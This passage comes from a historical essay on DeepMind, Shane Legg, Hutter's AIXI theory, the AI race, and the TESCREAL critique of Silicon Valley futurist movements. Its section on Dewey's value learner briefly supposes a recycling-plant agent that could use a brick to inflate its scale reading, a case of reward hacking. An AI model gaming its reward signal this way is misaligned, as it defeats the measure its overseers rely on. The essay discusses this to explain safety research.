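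A commenter, Vladimir, objected that beating other projects helps only if your own machine leads to a better outcome. Legg replied that this might not be hard when the competition wasn't even trying. His answer was good at the time but is weaker now, because DeepMind's main rivals have safety teams, and the first of those rivals was founded partly out of fear of DeepMind.

The evidence for this is in emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others that December. Two months later Musk told his colleagues there that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff with their own worries about safety left to found Anthropic. Each of these companies could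 make Legg's argument about the ones before it. The review that describes the 2010 summit calls DeepMind's founders the team that "would inaugurate the AI race", and this evidence makes that hard to deny.

Whether the race made things worse depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that without DeepMind a careless company would build the first AGI, with a 50% risk of catastrophe, and that a careful company could cut the risk to 30% by building it first. If the careful company enters and has a 40% chance of being first, the overall risk falls from 50% to 42%. But if its entry starts a race that makes everyone cut corners, and this adds more than eight percentage points to the risk whoever wins, staying out would have been safer. Nobody can measure these numbers, and people who agree about everything else can guess them differently and reach opposite conclusions.

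In Legg's favour, the race had other causes. The Toronto network that set off the bidding in 2012 owed nothing to DeepMind. Neither did the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which other researchers at Google developed. DeepMind underestimated how much it could gain by simply making models larger, according to the LessWrong review, and fell behind for a while from about 2019. Altman also assumed in his email that somebody would build AGI. DeepMind probably brought the race forward, but it is hard to believe that no race would have happened without it.

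The safety research is real too, though some of it had mixed effects. In 2017 Legg and Leike worked with OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. The system learned to do a backflip from about 900 answers, though nobody had been able to write down a good reward for that task. The method teaches machines goals that people can recognise but can't specify. It later did much to make ChatGPT polite and useful enough to sell, and ChatGPT's success in 2022 sped up the AI race more than anything DeepMind had done.

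The weakest part of Legg's plan is the step from building the first AGI to deciding what happens to it. He needed a careful group to be ahead and to stay in charge. Since 2014, DeepMind has given up most of its control, with the loss of the ethics board, the failed bid for independence and this year's reorganisation, and in late 2026 it isn't clearly ahead. If another company builds the first AGI, Legg may still influence it through published research and former colleagues such as Leike, but he won't control it.

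Legg told the Financial Times in September that AI's abilities must not get ahead of its safety, and that it was too early to say AGI had arrived. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had just called on the industry to slow its releases of the most advanced models without pausing development. Constantin reports that Legg called the idea "worth considering" and said people needed to discuss how to do it. Supporting a slowdown would be a welcome step from someone in his position, but an industry-wide slowdown would also suit a company trying to catch up. It would be better evidence that his plan is working if Google held back one of its own models, at a real cost, because Legg's council had advised it.

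## How independent this work was of the Californian AI safety movement

Legg spoke at the Singularity Institute's 2010 summit, met Thiel through people around the institute, and argued with Yudkowsky about safety. Some critics go much further and trace the whole race to build AGI, along with the fear of it, to a group of futurist movements now centred on Silicon Valley. If they are right, those movements may have influenced universal AI more than is apparent from its equations.

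### The TESCREAL argument

The best-known of these critics are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who in 2024 published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The acronym covers seven movements. The dates in the table come from Globaia's simplified digest of the paper.

| Movement | Central idea | Took shape |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to turn humans into something greater | 1957 as a word, late 1980s as a movement |
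| Extropianism | The same, with free markets and no limits to growth | 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | An intelligence explosion is coming | 1991 as a word |
| Modern cosmism | Merge with machines and remake the universe | 2010 |
| Rationalism | Train people to reason better, especially about AI | 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Calculate how to do the most good | 2011 |
| Longtermism | Give priority to the far future | Late 2010s |

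Gebru and Torres group these movements because the same people have been involved in several of them. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, was an extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later helped to found longtermism. Gebru and Torres also trace the movements to eugenics through transhumanism. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

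In their account, members of these movements want AGI because a superintelligence could build a paradise of immortal, enhanced beings spread across space, but fear it because a badly made one would destroy that future. Gebru therefore calls the promise of utopia and the warning of apocalypse two sides of the same coin. Her institute, DAIR, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

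Torres and Gebru include DeepMind in this story. In the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, Torres names it first among the companies racing to build AGI. Gebru said at a July 2023 event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that DeepMind's founders, "especially Shane Legg, are in this bundle", and pointed to the money from Musk and Thiel.

The critics treat ideology as only part of the explanation. Torres acknowledged in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Microsoft and Google are after profit. Globaia's digest adds that many people working on AI don't realize how close they are to these movements.

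Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Hutter's university in Canberra, told Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) that the TESCREAL framework is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that what counts as polemical depends on who is judging, and that the movement is dangerous enough to justify some anger. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, another opponent of the framework, asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative. Brennan's main complaint is that it lumps together people who disagree about nearly everything that matters. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal.

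Torres answers that family disputes can be vicious. That's true, but it makes Torres's theory hard to test, because agreement and disagreement both fit it. A better test is to ask who learned from whom, who funded the research, and who started a company based on it, and for universal AI these questions have different answers.

### Where the ideas came from

The mathematics of AIXI is independent of the seven movements in the bundle. Hutter combined Solomonoff's and Kolmogorov's work from the 1960s with decision theory, which was older still, and set out the definition in April 2000. Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute in Atlanta that July and moved it to California only in 2005. Four of the seven movements took shape after Hutter's definition. The three older ones could have influenced him in principle, but nothing in the derivation depends on them. Schmidhuber wrote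 his diploma thesis on programs that learn how to learn in 1987, a year before the extropian movement began.

The theorists held university posts and published much of their research through ordinary academic channels. Springer published Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI, and the paper on universal intelligence appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines*. Legg noted in his thesis that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal.

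The charge of eugenics needs a closer look here because intelligence testing and eugenics developed together. Legg's collection of definitions of intelligence includes entries from Lewis Terman and Cyril Burt, who both supported eugenics, and from Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, whose book *The Bell Curve* caused an uproar over its claims about race and IQ. Torres counts approving citations of Murray as evidence against longtermists. But Legg quotes only two words from Herrnstein and Murray, "cognitive ability", in a list that also includes dictionaries and Wikipedia, and he neither praises nor criticises them.

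The definition therefore drew on the psychology of intelligence, and some of the psychologists were eugenicists. The formula does not involve heredity or rank groups of people, and Legg and Hutter rejected an IQ-style scale. A critic could still object that putting all minds on one scale is a habit inherited from IQ testing. The objection has some merit, because the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. But it is an objection to measuring intelligence with a single number, and it would apply whoever had invented the formula.

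Legg's belief that superintelligence might arrive soon has a different origin from his mathematics. In a 2023 interview, he said he formed it around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, the best-known singularitarian. His thesis also cites Kurzweil for its estimate of the brain's computing power. It is therefore fair to credit the bundle with part of Legg's motivation, though not with Hutter's equation.

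### Who paid

Public money paid for most of the early theory. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded Legg's doctorate, and the Australian Research Council later supported Hutter's group in Canberra.

According to TEDAI's speaker biography *Shane Legg*, Legg's thesis work won the Canadian Singularity Institute research prize, so the award came from the institute's Canadian branch and not directly from California. The prize was for work Legg had already done. In 2016 Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors won a prize named after Kurzweil for their paper on self-modifying agents.

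Money from effective altruists arrived later. In his early papers with Hutter, Cohen thanks Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, and the Australian Research Council. In his recent papers with Hutter, Wyeth thanks the Long-Term Future Fund, another effective altruist body. There is no record of these movements funding AIXI itself, but they have funded some of the research on making such agents safe.

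DeepMind depended more on money from these circles, through Thiel, Musk and Tallinn, but their stakes weren't equally important. In the forum thread *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, a commenter who is evidently Tallinn writes that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

### Contacts with the Singularity Institute

Legg heard Yudkowsky speak in New York around 2000. He later recalled, in a comment on Yudkowsky's blog, that Yudkowsky had seemed to think the singularity really could arrive within ten years.

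In the last pages of his 2008 thesis, Legg recommended the institute as "perhaps the premier organisation" devoted to the safe development of powerful AI. He pointed to its 2007 conference as a sign that serious people were taking an interest. The speakers included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Google's research director Peter Norvig, Thiel and Kurzweil. According to Legg, the institute listed one of Hutter's papers among its core readings, and Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with it, was examining whether AIXI could be used to study safety.

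Hutter and Schmidhuber had fewer ties to the institute, but both spoke at its 2009 summit in New York. Hutter's 2012 article on the singularity quotes Yudkowsky and discusses the summits. The article's story of ever-faster computers had appeared in a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, but Hutter used it to question whether intelligence would explode at all, so the citation is evidence of contact but not of agreement.

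Legg also disagreed with Yudkowsky on technical points. Yudkowsky had proposed measuring an optimiser's power in bits, based on how small a share of possible outcomes is at least as good as the one it achieves. Legg objected that a tiny target can be easy to hit. A ball that rolls to the lowest of a quadrillion positions in a smooth bowl scores about 50 bits. Finding a 12-digit code takes about 500 billion guesses on average but scores only 40. Legg said he had already run into such problems in his own work on defining machine intelligence. The exchange suggests that the two had reached the same question separately.

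### What Yudkowsky's circle took from AIXI

On the technical side, the clearer influence ran from Lugano to California. In February 2003 Yudkowsky posted a challenge called "Breaking AIXI-tl" to a mailing list on AGI. Hutter had argued that AIXI*tl*, the computable version of AIXI, would do at least as well as any other agent with the same limits on program length and running time. Yudkowsky imagined a game in which a player must decide whether to cooperate with a copy of itself. A person can reason that the copy will think the same way, and so cooperate. AIXI*tl* can't reason like this, because its copy is too large and slow to be one of the programs it considers. In 2025, Hutter and his colleagues at Google described embedded agents that do cooperate with their copies.

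Peter de Blanc, a researcher associated with the institute, found a different problem in 2009. He proved, under some assumptions, that a universal agent can't calculate expected utility if utility has no upper or lower limit. Suppose that for every *n* there is a hypothesis with a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ that predicts a utility of 3ⁿ. The hypotheses contribute 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and so on to the expected utility, so the total grows without limit and the agent can't use it to compare plans. Hutter's agents avoid this because their rewards are bounded.

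Yudkowsky later called AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", comparing it to the idealised objects in physics lessons. After the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, much of its research concerned problems that AIXI leaves out, such as how an agent can reason about a world it is part of and trust its successors.

From 2016 it makes little sense to describe the safety research as independent, because the two groups were writing papers together. That year Leike, who had studied under Hutter, published a paper with MIRI's Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein that used reflective oracles to let several ideal agents learn about one another. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* with Orseau the same year, was affiliated with both MIRI and Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

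AIXI also reached a much wider audience indirectly, through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). To explain how a machine might learn human values, Bostrom drew on *Learning What to Value*, a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, then at the Singularity Institute. Dewey started with an AIXI-style reward maximiser and changed what it maximises:

```
reward maximiser:   expected value of   r₁ + … + rₘ
value learner:      expected value of   Σ P(U | history) · U(history)

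U
```

Here *U* is a possible utility function, and *P*(*U* | history) is the probability, given everything that has happened, that it is the right one. Suppose the agent in the recycling plant is 90% sure that people value sorted glass and 10% sure that they value a high reading on the scale. An honest day is worth 0.6 either way. A day with the brick is worth 1 if people value the reading and nothing if they value glass, so its expected value is only 0.1. A jump in the reading isn't by itself evidence that people wanted it to jump. But somebody has to specify what counts as evidence about human values, and neither Dewey nor Bostrom solved that problem.

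Bostrom's main argument doesn't depend on AIXI. He reasons mostly in ordinary prose, from the possibility of an intelligence explosion and the observation that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources. AIXI gave him a precise way to state some of the problems, but he would probably have reached similar conclusions without it.

### Who carried it into industry

The critics' case is strongest on the companies. Gebru says that deep-learning researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton were originally outside the bundle, and that DeepMind and OpenAI brought the two groups together. Her account fits DeepMind's early years quite well, since the company's methods came largely from neural-network research and some of its money came from people worried or excited about superintelligence. But it leaves out universal AI, which had its own history before either group took much notice of it.

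The name AGI has a similarly mixed history. Torres credits Goertzel, a leading cosmist, with coining the term in 2007, which leaves out Legg and Gubrud. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term appealed to researchers who thought that projects like Deep Blue had narrowed their field and wanted to return to its original goal. Both accounts can be true, since the new name described a goal that went back at least to Herbert Simon's forecast of 1965.

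People from these movements helped to start the AGI companies. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service. The evidence that the founders were pursuing the cosmic utopia Torres describes is much weaker. Legg ended his thesis by hoping for an age of prosperity and warning of disaster, the combination Gebru and Torres would expect, but he wrote nothing there about posthumans or colonising the universe. Schmidhuber sounds much more like a cosmist, since he expects machines to spread through the galaxy. Yet he had far fewer ties to the Singularity Institute than Legg did, so shared beliefs are poor evidence of membership in the same movement.
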